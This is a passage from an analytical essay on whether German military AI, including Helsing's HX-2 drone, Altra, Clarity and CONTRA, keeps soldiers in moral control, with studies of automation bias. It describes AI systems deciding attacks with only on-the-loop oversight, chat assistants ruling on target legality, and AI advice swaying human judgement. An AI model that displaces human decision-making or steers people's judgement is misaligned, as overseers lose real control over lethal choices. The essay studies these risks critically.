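The value lead then looks for whatever could undermine each requirement and sets controls against it. Developers might have to prove that the countdown is also correct on data the software has never processed, or publish their test data. For ordinary risks, such as too few tests, the value lead estimates the probability and gives more weight to the more serious ones. Hofstetter and Verbovszky treat the 98.9 percent figure differently because it bears directly on human dignity. They rule out any ranking in this case and call for a separate assessment of the technology.

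The method has an advantage over the companies' public statements because a safeguard such as a countdown can be tested. An outside inspector could also use the tables to find out who asked for a safeguard and whether it was kept after the ranking.

However, these requirements leave out much of the original value. Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that with such requirements "the ethics of an AI become measurable", but a test of the countdown measures only whether the countdown is right. None of the three requires the display to show the target or the people next to it. Even if the probability is accurate, about 11 in every 1,000 targets with that score are not legitimate, and the operator cannot tell from the number whether a given target is one of them. The countdown shows the consequence of waiting, but nothing guarantees a minimum time to think. One of the officers said that a purely statistical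 decision comes about when someone has seen a thing ten times and assumes it will be right the eleventh time too. The Smart Gepard could pass every test even if its operator made decisions this way.

This is a weakness of the example more than of the standard, which would allow stricter requirements. For a strike drone, the developers could specify that the confirmation key stays locked until the operator has a current image of the target and the ground around it. Whether the product includes such a requirement depends on who takes part and how they rank it. Enemy soldiers and the civilians near a target are also affected, but they are unlikely to take part.

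The standard's philosophical basis does not remove this discretion. The standard relies on Max Scheler, a German philosopher who held that values exist independently of what anyone thinks of them. Hofstetter and Verbovszky see this as the remedy for the officers' many conflicting ideas. In practice, the value lead still decides which of those ideas counts as a core value, subject to the stakeholders' approval. The Smart Gepard is also only an illustration, and the studies do not report on soldiers using a system designed in this way.

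### The Hensoldt and Fraunhofer study

Engineers at Hensoldt, which makes military sensors, and at the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB have worked on the same problem without mentioning Innere Führung. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) compares existing principles from the American defence department, NATO and a paper for a British defence laboratory, then condenses them into five.

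| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Users can understand a result and how the software reached it, and records allow a later audit |
| Proportionality | Recommendations respect humanitarian law and the rules of engagement, and weigh the threat against the risks of a response |
| Governability | A person can override the software at any point or switch it off |
| Responsibility | The user makes the decision and answers for it; engineers are responsible for how they develop the software |
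| Reliability | The software detects objects well, raises few false alarms and reports when it is unsure |

The study deals with software that finds and assesses possible targets, the stage the drone makers say least about. It applies the principles to three invented scenes. In the first, a submarine officer examines a periscope image with three vessels. The software labels two as civilian but cannot clearly classify the third. To show that this is technically realistic, the engineers ran a classifier on a photograph chosen for the purpose. The classifier gave 28 percent for a training ship, which they count as rather civilian, and 20 percent for a military patrol boat. To continue, the officer has to click on a warning that the software needs help. Heatmaps then show which parts of the image led to each score. The military score came from an object at the bow, which the officer recognises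 as a whaling harpoon. The submarine dives to avoid a collision.

The second scene is set at a military camp. An airborne sensor detects a fast vehicle and a group of people, and the software cannot determine whether the people are playing, running or digging. The officer points cameras at both and sees that the group is children playing and the vehicle is a truck carrying armed men. The software suggests asking the local police to lead the children away and recommends stronger measures against the truck. The officer can act before any recommendation appears or wait for more information, and may have information from the radio that the software lacks.

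In the third scene the software takes over more of the judgement. An operator uses an AI chat assistant to watch a city on the edge of a demilitarised zone. When an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, the operator asks whether the vehicle is now an eligible target. The assistant answers no, because of the school. A second assistant later reports that a hostile convoy has passed a set point and has become a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves it.

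Anneken and colleagues describe the human in such scenes as "the final and sole decision-maker". Formally this is true of both the submarine officer and the operator in the city. But the officer draws a conclusion from evidence, including the reason for the software's doubt, while the operator is given a ruling on whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Under Innere Führung, that legal and moral question is for the soldier to decide. Anneken and colleagues write that the operator verifies the ruling, but they do not say how or how long this takes. They also acknowledge that an assistant based on a language model could make inappropriate suggestions if it retrieved outdated or incorrect information.

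The proposed safeguards are warnings about uncertainty, heatmaps, compulsory clicks, a log of everything the software displayed and the user did, and the option to override. The heatmap helps a soldier judge the software's output better than the Smart Gepard's bare percentage does, because it can show that the software relied on a bad reason. The compulsory click is less useful than it seems. Anneken and colleagues want the log to ensure that the officer was aware of new information, but it can only prove that the officer clicked. After a wrong attack, such a record could make a hurried operator look fully informed.

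None of the scenes involved a trial with real users. They also favour the software, which either signals uncertainty or turns out to be right. A confident mistake, such as labelling a whaler as a patrol boat at 97 percent, would be more dangerous for human control because it would trigger no warning. Anneken and colleagues mention the danger of a wrong military label but do not work through such a case. The press release nevertheless claims more than the scenes support. According to Fraunhofer IOSB's *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025), transparent decisions, clear control mechanisms and explainable AI mean that human control "always" remains assured.

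### Whether a product can embody the doctrine

Hofstetter and Verbovszky's own argument is the best reason not to take the title of their study literally. They write that a machine has no consciousness or motives and cannot give itself laws, so it never acts freely, and that only a human being can bear responsibility. Their example is a car that will not start until everyone has buckled up. Unlike a person who obeys the law, the car could not have broken the rule it enforces. The same is true of a Smart Gepard that cannot fire without authorisation. It may be an excellent safeguard, but it has not learned Innere Führung, because the doctrine concerns soldiers who can refuse.

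The same difference undermines a comparison made by one colonel in the study. The Bundeswehr leads by mission command, in which superiors set the goal and leave the method to their subordinates. The colonel thought this the right philosophy for AI, which is also given the "what" and works out the "how". But another officer pointed out that mission command in the Bundeswehr also relies on subordinates to stop and speak up when an order is obviously criminal. A drone sent to destroy a howitzer cannot object to its order when a school bus stops beside the gun, unless an engineer foresaw that case.

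In *Innere Führung im Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a paper in the foundation's volume, the soldiers Bodemann and Popp call the individual conscience the last authority, which AI cannot and must not replace. If humans no longer had the final responsibility, they write, it would mean a farewell to Innere Führung. Bodemann and Popp think it grossly negligent for a superior to ignore the technology, but they expect soldiers to keep checking its results, which they call *Hinterbandkontrolle*, a sound engineering term for listening to what the tape has actually recorded. They also want the Bundeswehr to ask of any AI whether it turns soldiers from people who act responsibly into mere objects.

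In the same volume, Högl and Jüngst's *Innere Führung und Künstliche Intelligenz zusammen denken und gestalten* proposes the slogan that would suit a manufacturer best, "Innere Führung by Design", modelled on the practice of building security into software from the start. They also imagine AI as a "citizen in Unicode" alongside the citizen in uniform. However, they propose this for AI outside weapons, such as Prometheus, a crisis-warning program that reduces more than 10,000 reports a day to about 50. For lethal weapons they insist that a human take the final decision, so a company that used their slogan for a strike drone would contradict their argument.

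Their position is also stricter than current policy. The Bundeswehr (2026) says that people should keep making the important decisions, but according to Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, the government now considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement.

From the technical side, Koch replies in the conclusion to *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz* that judgement needs support. He argues that AI helps people with perception and with carrying out their decisions, and that without such help they could not remain capable of acting in a modern war. He regards the machine as an object, "something" for "someone", and sees the danger in people who refuse to take responsibility. He therefore wants to develop Innere Führung further, towards a "digital ethos" that enables soldiers to use the technology rightly.

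This reply is right that soldiers need information. Nobody can make a conscientious decision about a howitzer thirty kilometres away without a camera, and the submarine officer spared the whaler partly because of the heatmap. One of Hofstetter's interviewees similarly said that software could save soldiers from mistakes that would weigh on them for the rest of their lives. But Koch's distinction between object and subject does not show when support has become replacement. The chat assistant in the city is also an object, yet it answers the question that the soldier should be thinking about. Högl and Jüngst offer a more practical test, writing that soldiers who do not understand even roughly how a program arrives at its picture of the situation cannot decide on that basis with a secure conscience.

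Bussmann poses a harder challenge to the doctrine by arguing that massacres such as the one at My Lai in Vietnam are human acts, which strict rules might prevent an AI from committing. He hopes that more precise weapons will reduce destruction. A machine without hatred could behave better than some soldiers, but it would also carry out a criminal order that its rules did not forbid. Innere Führung was meant to end that kind of obedience. Bussmann points out that an AI has no conscience and perceives pixels, features and probabilities, not a person. He also warns that killing becomes easier as it becomes more abstract, though he wants more psychological research on what changes when a machine selects the target. If he is right, a well-designed screen could help a soldier make a moral judgement while also weakening the soldier's reluctance to kill.

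The debate continues inside the Bundeswehr. In March 2026 its university in Hamburg held a conference on AI that Bussmann helped to organise (Helmut-Schmidt-Universität, 2026). The programme listed a keynote by Major General Ansgar Meyer of the Zentrum Innere Führung, the Bundeswehr's centre for the doctrine, titled "Fighting with AI: a decision without conscience?" It also listed a talk by another officer on whether Innere Führung and AI contradict each other.

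Nobody in this debate wants to hold the machine responsible, but they disagree about how far responsibility extends beyond the user. According to another chapter of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung volume, many experts in international law fear a gap in responsibility if autonomy in weapons spreads without regulation. Hofstetter's officers would close this gap by holding the military leader responsible. Bussmann also places the main responsibility on whoever launches a system knowing that they cannot fully control it, but he adds that programmers make decisions too and that everyone involved has their own duties. His view fits the facts better, since the officer at the button cannot know whether the Smart Gepard shows 98.9 percent because of a programming error.

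One officer said it matters that a person answers for the result because, even if an AI's decision led to fewer deaths on one's own side, the relatives of the dead would have no one to talk to about it. An audit log can help in such a conversation by establishing what an officer knew, but somebody still has to explain the decision to fire. The officers also want to choose for themselves whether to use the AI, but no manufacturer can grant that, because it depends on orders.

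## What the drones and targeting software leave to a person

The army decides whether soldiers must use an AI weapon, but the manufacturer's design largely determines what soldiers can still change once it is flying. Helsing's managers have described the HX-2 drone in enough detail to follow a mission from the target report to the impact. Their description is of the drone as designed, and a delivered drone may lack some of the functions they mention.

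### An HX-2 mission in order

The mission starts when the drone receives the target report that Köhler described. For the howitzer at the edge of the wood, the report would contain only the gun's position and the word "howitzer". A person can still change everything at this point, for example by asking for a second look or choosing another weapon. But such a short report may leave out the farmhouse nearby, in which case the operator has to know about the house already or notice it later through the drone's camera.

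The operator then gives the launch command, which does not yet commit anyone to an attack. According to *DSEI 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025), Helsing's ground station lets operators upload a mission to a drone, take control of the drone and designate a target. Operators can therefore intervene while the radio link works. It is unclear whether taking control means steering by hand or only sending new instructions, and whether it is still possible in the final dive.

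The target report gets older during the flight. Calibre Defence gives the drone's top speed as 220 km/h on the final approach. Even at that speed it would need just over eight minutes to reach a howitzer 30 km away, and it presumably cruises more slowly. In eight minutes the gun crew can drive off, and a farmer on foot can walk more than 700 metres.

The HX-2 can fly to its search area without satellite navigation, which is easy to jam. Its software works out the drone's position by comparing hundreds of terrain features, seen by a camera in the drone's underside, with a digital map stored on board. The operator does not have to fly the drone, but if the software gets the position wrong, the drone will search the wrong area and may find a howitzer there as well. Calibre Defence calls the navigation safe and precise but gives no margin of error. An operator could catch such a mistake by comparing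 the camera image with a map, if the ground station shows both.

In the target area, automatic target recognition takes over. Calibre Defence writes that the system uses "context-related comparisons" as well as the camera image, but doesn't explain what the context is. If it includes the target report, the drone is not an independent check on that report, because a reported howitzer would make the software more likely to identify one at that spot. The software also picks one of the shapes in the wood to present as the target. Köhler did not say whether the operator also sees the rejected shapes or how certain the identification was.

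Köhler gave more detail about how the drone was trained to fly. According to UAS Vision, Helsing used up about 30 drones a week for roughly two years, or some 3,000 in total. The flights supplied data for a simulation that can train the software much faster than field flights can. Köhler said it takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights to calibrate a system that reaches its target reliably in all kinds of conditions. This work trained the drone to hit its target, but it does not show how well the software distinguishes a howitzer from a farmer's trailer.

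Next the operator confirms that the drone has found the right target. This is the main human decision of the mission, and it requires a working two-way link to carry the image to the operator and the confirmation back to the drone. Köhler's account omits details that affect the quality of this decision, such as how sharp the image is and how long the drone can circle while the operator thinks. It also omits what happens if the operator refuses. The drone could return, or it could keep searching and propose the next shape that resembles a howitzer.

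Once the operator confirms, the drone attacks by itself, using terminal guidance. Köhler says a single mistake is enough for the drone to hit the ground instead of the target. Helsing wants future versions to recognise where a tank's protection is weakest and choose the angle of attack accordingly, so the software would make another choice after the operator's approval. The direction of the dive affects where a drone lands if it misses, so an operator who had checked that the farmhouse lay north of the gun would need to know which side the drone was coming from.

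At top speed, the drone covers the last 183 metres in the three seconds that Köhler considers decisive. Even with a perfect link, an operator would have those three seconds to recognise a child beside the gun, react and get an order to the drone. After the impact, people can only assess the damage and decide whether to attack again.

A Virtus mission begins similarly but may differ at the confirmation step, which Stark's representative called an option. Because the Virtus can land, a crew may recover the drone after calling off an attack, which makes that decision less expensive.

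### When the link fails after approval

Once the operator has confirmed the target, the HX-2 can finish the attack without a radio link. The farther the drone is from the target when the link fails, the more can change before it arrives. If the link fails at an assumed distance of 2 km, a drone flying at 220 km/h (about 61 metres a second) needs about 33 seconds to reach the target. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers about 49 metres in that time. The table repeats the calculation for shorter distances and adds a vehicle moving at an assumed 30 km/h.

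| Assumed distance to the target when the link fails | Time to impact | Distance a person walks | Distance a vehicle drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 33 seconds | 49 m | 273 m |
| 1 km | 16 seconds | 25 m | 136 m |
| 500 m | 8 seconds | 12 m | 68 m |
| 183 m | 3 seconds | 4.5 m | 25 m |

Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine* gives a higher top speed of 250 km/h, which would cut the 33 seconds to 29. But the drone may not fly the whole 2 km at top speed, and a slower approach gives people more time to move into danger.

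An operator approves an attack based on what they see at that moment. Control until impact would also let them react to what happens afterwards. If someone comes out of the farmhouse and walks up to the howitzer ten seconds after the approval, an operator with a link may still be able to call off the attack. An operator without a link will probably not even see the person. The approval may have been reasonable when it was given, but it did not take that person into account.

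Armies have long accepted a similar limit with artillery, since nobody can recall a shell, and at long range it flies for more than 33 seconds. In one respect the HX-2 gives people more control than a howitzer does, because its camera shows the target shortly before the attack. The comparison works well for bystanders who walk into the danger area but less well for a moving target, because a shell lands near the place the gun crew aimed at, whereas the HX-2 follows the vehicle the operator confirmed. If that vehicle drives on at 30 km/h, after 33 seconds it will be about 275 metres further along the road, perhaps in a village street the operator never looked at.

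Software could reduce this danger, because the drone's camera keeps working when the radio fails. Developers could program the drone to break off if the vehicle leaves an area the operator has marked, or if people appear next to it. The improvements Köhler described are instead meant to hit the target harder and defeat its countermeasures. A break-off function would reduce the number of successful strikes, and an enemy who knew about it could try to trigger it.

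The rule that a drone turns back if it loses contact before approval also gives an operator who expects jamming around the howitzer a reason to approve early, while the link still works. The drone then flies a longer stretch that nobody can interrupt. How early an operator can approve depends on the distance at which the drone's camera recognises a howitzer, because the software has to find the target before anyone can confirm it. Readers could therefore judge human control better from this distance than from the drone's range of 100 km, which almost every description gives.

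### Approval as a software setting

Brünjes conceded that the HX-2 could technically attack without a link. It therefore waits for the operator's confirmation only because Helsing programmed it to. A drone that waits for approval would look the same from the outside as one that does not.

Airbus' *Bird of Prey* (2026) presents the company's own drone for shooting down one-way attack drones. After identifying a threat, it requests the operator's permission to attack. It attacks once the operator agrees "or, depending on the chosen setup, does not intervene". The operator is in the loop if the drone must wait for agreement, and on the loop if it attacks unless the operator intervenes. Airbus describes both setups as ones in which a human operator "stays involved".

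This does not prove that the HX-2 has the same switch. Barone reports that Helsing's training simulator has several autonomy modes, but they may only change how much the operator steers. Barone also reports that the operator keeps authority over the attack. Stark's ambiguous "option" of manual confirmation is closer to the Airbus description.

It also matters who can change the setting. If the operator can switch off the confirmation during a mission, the safeguard depends on that person's discipline when ten enemy vehicles are approaching. If a commander has to switch it off beforehand, someone is at least responsible for the order. If the change requires new software from Helsing, soldiers cannot make it under pressure, but the company can make it for all its customers' drones with an update.

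### One operator for several drones

Helsing wants to use its Altra software to change the ratio of one operator to one drone. In Rozouvan's report, Scherf describes the aim as "less operators and more drones".

Soldiers see Altra's live picture of possible targets on ground stations and handheld devices. The software then proposes which weapon should attack which target. Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* calls these proposals "AI-aided effector assignments" and says they reduce the operator's load. Altra also corrects the aim of artillery automatically.

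A single operator can control several HX-2s as a swarm. Helsing's *Europe's tech leaders join forces for sovereign control of drone swarms* (2025) defines swarming as drones communicating and synchronising with each other during a mission. The Altra software generates the plan for the swarm, and soldiers prepare and launch the drones. Onboard AI evaluates the sensor data during the flight, and the results go up the chain of command through SitaWare, a command system from the Danish company Systematic.

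If one operator is responsible for ten HX-2s and has to make a confirmation decision for each within the same five minutes, that leaves an average of 30 seconds per drone. In that time the operator must take in a new image, recall what that drone is looking for, compare the two, check the surroundings and answer. This may be enough time for a tank in an open field, but it is very little for a shape under netting next to a farmhouse.

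The calculation assumes that requests arrive at regular intervals and that the operator has nothing else to do. However, Helsing advertises Altra for attacks in which several weapons hit at the same time or overwhelm a defence by their number. The drones in such attacks have to arrive together, so their requests will tend to as well. If all ten requests came within one minute, the operator would have six seconds for each.

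The drones could also circle until the operator has decided on all ten and then attack together. The operator would have 30 seconds for each decision, but the first approval would be four and a half minutes old when the drones dive, long enough for a person to walk about 400 metres. Helsing could have the software show each target again just before the attack, but the operator would then be short of time again.

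Helsing's claims about speed are less alarming than they sound. Maxwell Adams, a director of product management at the company, told Rozouvan that combining Altra and SitaWare was about ten times faster than the present method, but he was comparing it with one operator who flies one drone and reviews the images after the mission. Much of the gain could come from evaluating the images during the flight, which would not reduce the time a person has to approve an attack. Helsing presents the figure on its website as "A 10x Force Multiplier", and Barone notes that it is difficult to verify from public information.

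Helsing is probably right that a good proposal makes a single decision easier. An operator's total workload can still grow if they have to make more of these decisions. A customer could prevent this by limiting how many drones may wait for one person's approval at once, even if that person supervises many more in flight.

### Clarity and the choice of targets

By the time an operator sees a howitzer through the HX-2's camera, the howitzer has already been picked out from many other possible targets, increasingly with the help of software. According to Breaking Defense's *Helsing, Systematic partner on AI enabled swarm capabilities for European recon strikes* (2025), adding SitaWare to Altra lets users compile target lists, write plans and orders, and assign weapons.

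On 11 November 2026 Helsing presented Clarity, a platform that starts earlier in the process. *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (hartpunkt, 2026) describes its purpose as detecting and allocating targets. Clarity runs hundreds of AI agents, programs that work through a task in several steps by themselves. *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that they draw on sensor data, public sources, written reports and a military unit's existing systems. They look for military equipment and positions and present what they find to a person. Clarity then prepares the information a weapon needs for the attack.

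Helsing says that humans stay in command and that an operator reviews the evidence, selects each object to attack and authorises every hand-off to a weapon. Clarity nominates a target only if independent sources agree, the software's confidence is high and an operator confirms. It records each decision with the name of the person who made it. This is much more specific than the general assurances about human oversight, and it covers target selection, which the company had said little about for the HX-2.

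Requiring more than one source is a safeguard, but its value depends on how independent the sources are. If two sources each mistake a farmer's trailer for a howitzer in 5 percent of cases (an invented figure) and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same trailer in only 0.25 percent of cases. If both rely on the same drone image, they may be wrong together in the full 5 percent. This can easily happen when a written report describes an image that another agent has also analysed. The agents also share one body of evidence and one ontology, a common scheme of how the data fit together, so an early mistake could spread to many of them. Helsing would need to define "independent" in a way that excludes such cases and put a number on "high".

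Even a careful operator depends on what the software has done beforehand. Suppose one software agent labels the trailer a howitzer, and another finds a report of artillery fire from the same area. The operator sees two sources that agree and selects the target. The HX-2 receives the coordinates and the label "howitzer", flies to the wood and finds a long shape under netting. A second operator has to confirm that this is the object the first one selected, and it is. Both operators have made a formal decision, but the second was never asked whether the howitzer label was correct and may assume that the first had checked.

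Software also influences decisions through what it leaves out. An operator can reject a bad proposal but cannot judge a target that never appears on the list, or take account of a farmhouse that the agents left out as irrelevant. The order of the list also matters, because people under time pressure will start at the top. Refusing a proposal may also be harder once the software has assigned a drone and fitted it into a plan with nine others. The operator still makes the decision in a legal sense, and finding out whether people notice such errors in practice requires experiments. But a promise that a human decides is more meaningful if the human can search the original material as well as the software's selection from it.

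Human analysts also leave things out, and they have far more images than they can look at. A system that compares several sources may find a hospital in an old report that a tired analyst would have missed. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, recognises both the benefits and the risks, and argues that the more the AI proposes, the more important the person who confirms becomes and the heavier their burden. Linnemann welcomes the record of names because it lets people trace who decided. It remains open how much of the responsibility then stays with the operator. If the log contains only the operator's name, the operator would be the obvious person to blame for a mistake that began with an AI agent.

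The human checks that remain after Clarity passes a target to a weapon also depend on the weapon. With an HX-2, a person still has to confirm the target through the drone's camera. But Helsing designed Clarity to connect to weapons from any manufacturer, and some of these will not have a second confirmation. For an artillery shell, the authorisation in Clarity could be one of the last human decisions before the gun crew fires.

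Stenlund (2026), in *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem*, writes that Clarity has been tested in Ukraine. According to Stanciuc, Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force already uses Clarity or when it will enter service.

### CONTRA and air defence

On 26 October 2026, two weeks before Clarity, Helsing presented CONTRA, an air defence system whose software has considerably more freedom. CONTRA combines data from radar, cameras and acoustic sensors into one picture of the airspace and directs interceptors against drones and missiles. According to *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* (Safronov, 2026), it can handle hundreds or thousands of targets at once and "autonomously decides on target interception while maintaining human oversight".

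If this description is accurate, CONTRA has a human on the loop. Closer human control would be difficult against so many drones. If 100 arrived in five minutes, for example, one person would have three seconds to approve each interception. Russia uses about 4,000 of its newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones a month, according to Linnemann (2026), in *CONTRA*. Helsing wants to respond with large numbers of cheap interceptors, which cost less than $100,000 a shot according to Sprenger (2026), in *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's fast-flying Geran drones*.

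There are good reasons to accept more autonomy in an interceptor than in a strike drone. The attack drone it targets has no one on board and may hit a block of flats if the interceptor's operator hesitates. The serious errors would be ones such as attacking a civilian aircraft or one's own helicopter. People can reduce that risk before the attack begins by closing the airspace or restricting CONTRA to objects with a certain speed and course. They then contribute mainly by setting these limits, and oversight during the attack adds little unless the person can recognise an error within seconds.

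Helsing is developing two interceptors. The jet-powered AD-1 Inferno flies at more than 700 km/h. The rocket-powered AD-2 Ambush is supposed to reach about 2,500 km/h, at which speed it would cover 5 km in roughly seven seconds. The AD-1 could leave more time for a person to decide, because it launches as soon as the sensors detect a target and can stay in the air on standby for a long time. A crew could launch it first and decide on the attack while it is on its way. It is unclear from the descriptions whether CONTRA waits for such a decision.

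Scherf also said that the system can reassign interceptors to different targets, and that an interceptor can turn round after a miss and try again. Anyone who approves an interception would therefore be approving a series of possible attempts, in positions that nobody can predict. Each attempt can bring down wreckage in a different place, which matters over a city but may not matter much over open country.

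Helsing also designed CONTRA to keep working when communication links and parts of the system fail. The HX-2 breaks off its attack if it loses contact before approval, but a similar rule would make an air defence system useless when the enemy jams it. Helsing would need to explain what CONTRA may still attack when the supervising person can no longer reach it. Safronov reports that Helsing has signed a contract to supply the system, while the interceptors are still in testing.

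CONTRA also bears on the HX-2, the strike drone that the Bundeswehr is buying. Both run on Altra, and Scherf says that a system of this kind should control the HX-2 and another Helsing drone, the HX-1, alongside other weapons, but did not specify against which targets. An HX-2 under CONTRA's control will be slower than the rest of the system if it still waits for an operator to confirm each target. If it does not wait, Helsing will have a version of the HX-2 that attacks without individual approval, and whether an operator confirms each target will depend on the mode in which the drone is flying.

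## Experiments on whether human approval catches machine errors

Suppose an HX-2 misidentifies a farmer's trailer as a howitzer and an operator must confirm the target. The confirmation step protects the farmer only if the operator notices the mistake. One way to measure this is the error-catching rate, the share of wrong proposals that people reject. If operators reject 15 of 20 wrong targets, the rate is 75 percent.

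Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, lowers this rate. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003, in which the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and three people were killed. The established practice was to rely on the system's automatic settings. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

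Helsing acknowledges that workload, fatigue, perceived reliability and interface design influence human scrutiny. Researchers have tested all four influences, though not with German strike drones or their operators.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

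The robot disagreed with participants in half the rounds, regardless of who was right. They did not know this, but the robot's introduction had warned them that it could make mistakes. They had also seen pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, meant to make them take the task seriously.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before the advice to 53.8 percent after it. The online group's accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both groups also reversed their decision about whether to fire in more than 60 percent of these cases.

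Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". This is somewhat reassuring, because the error that matters most with a strike drone is mistaking a civilian for an enemy.

The task was also a memory test. The photograph that reappeared contained no evidence of who was there, so participants had nothing to check the robot against, whereas an HX-2 operator has a camera image. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble military procedure and call for studies with trained personnel. However, participants had an advantage over the operator because they had to commit to an answer before hearing the robot's assessment, while the HX-2 operator, by Köhler's account, starts from a target the drone has already found.

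### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, not including Germany, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They then received a recommendation that was right or wrong at random and supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst.

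Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn's modelled rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people too trusting, but these figures measure only how often people changed their answers, and changing was often right.

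In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. For the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could see enough to know it, their model predicts that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent.

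This is the best evidence that military training may help. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot prove training was the cause. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the comparison group and took the survey three years later.

The 8.3 percent figure covers only cadets who switched to the AI's wrong answer. It leaves out those who had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's advice and kept their answer, so the cadets did not necessarily catch the other 91.7 percent of errors. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they already shared the AI's mistake in 23 percent of cases. Together with the 8.3 percent who switched, about 31 percent would have ended up with the wrong answer, so the cadets would have caught roughly 69 percent of the AI's errors. The comparison group got only 52 percent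 right in practice, and the same calculation gives it a rate of about 34 percent. On these assumptions, most of the missed errors came from poor aircraft recognition rather than deference to the AI. Teaching drone operators to tell a howitzer from a trailer may therefore matter at least as much as warning them about automation bias.

The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The advice was equally random in both cases, so the description alone nearly doubled its influence. A manufacturer's advertised accuracy could affect operators in the same way. Kahn and colleagues see the difference between the two rates as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were accurate.

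Experiments with serving soldiers suggest that they distrust AI targeting software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. The experiments found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

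This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But being reluctant to approve a strike is different from recognising a wrong target, because a soldier who distrusts all AI proposals will reject good ones too.

In experiments by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The researchers think this was because participants were confident in what they perceived directly, but say that this may not hold on a real battlefield. A strike drone's operator has less reason for such confidence, because the same drone that proposes a target thirty kilometres away also provides the operator's view of it.

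Advice can also change moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human had almost the same effect. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, the study cannot show whether people catch errors. The result still matters for Innere Führung, which relies on the soldier's own conscience, because these cadets' moral judgements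 changed easily.

### Reliability, fatigue and the screen

Random advice is a harsh test because real targeting software should be right most of the time, which makes its errors rarer but possibly harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The radiologists were doing a task from their own work, so a lack of training cannot explain the whole effect.

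Vigilance may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of civilians supervising AI agents, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small. Participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect, so operators' stated confidence is a poor substitute for testing them.

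Fatigue seems to affect people's ability to tell whether they are right before it affects their accuracy. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 active-duty American military personnel, all formally trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed, stayed awake for about 24 hours. They completed four sessions of up to three hours each. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets and sometimes circled the wrong object. Their accuracy with the software stayed stable, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. A tired drone operator might similarly judge most targets well but be less able to tell which ones need a second look. The comparison is limited because a drone operator's target can move while being studied,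 unlike the seabed. Smith and colleagues also withhold the software's error rates for security reasons.

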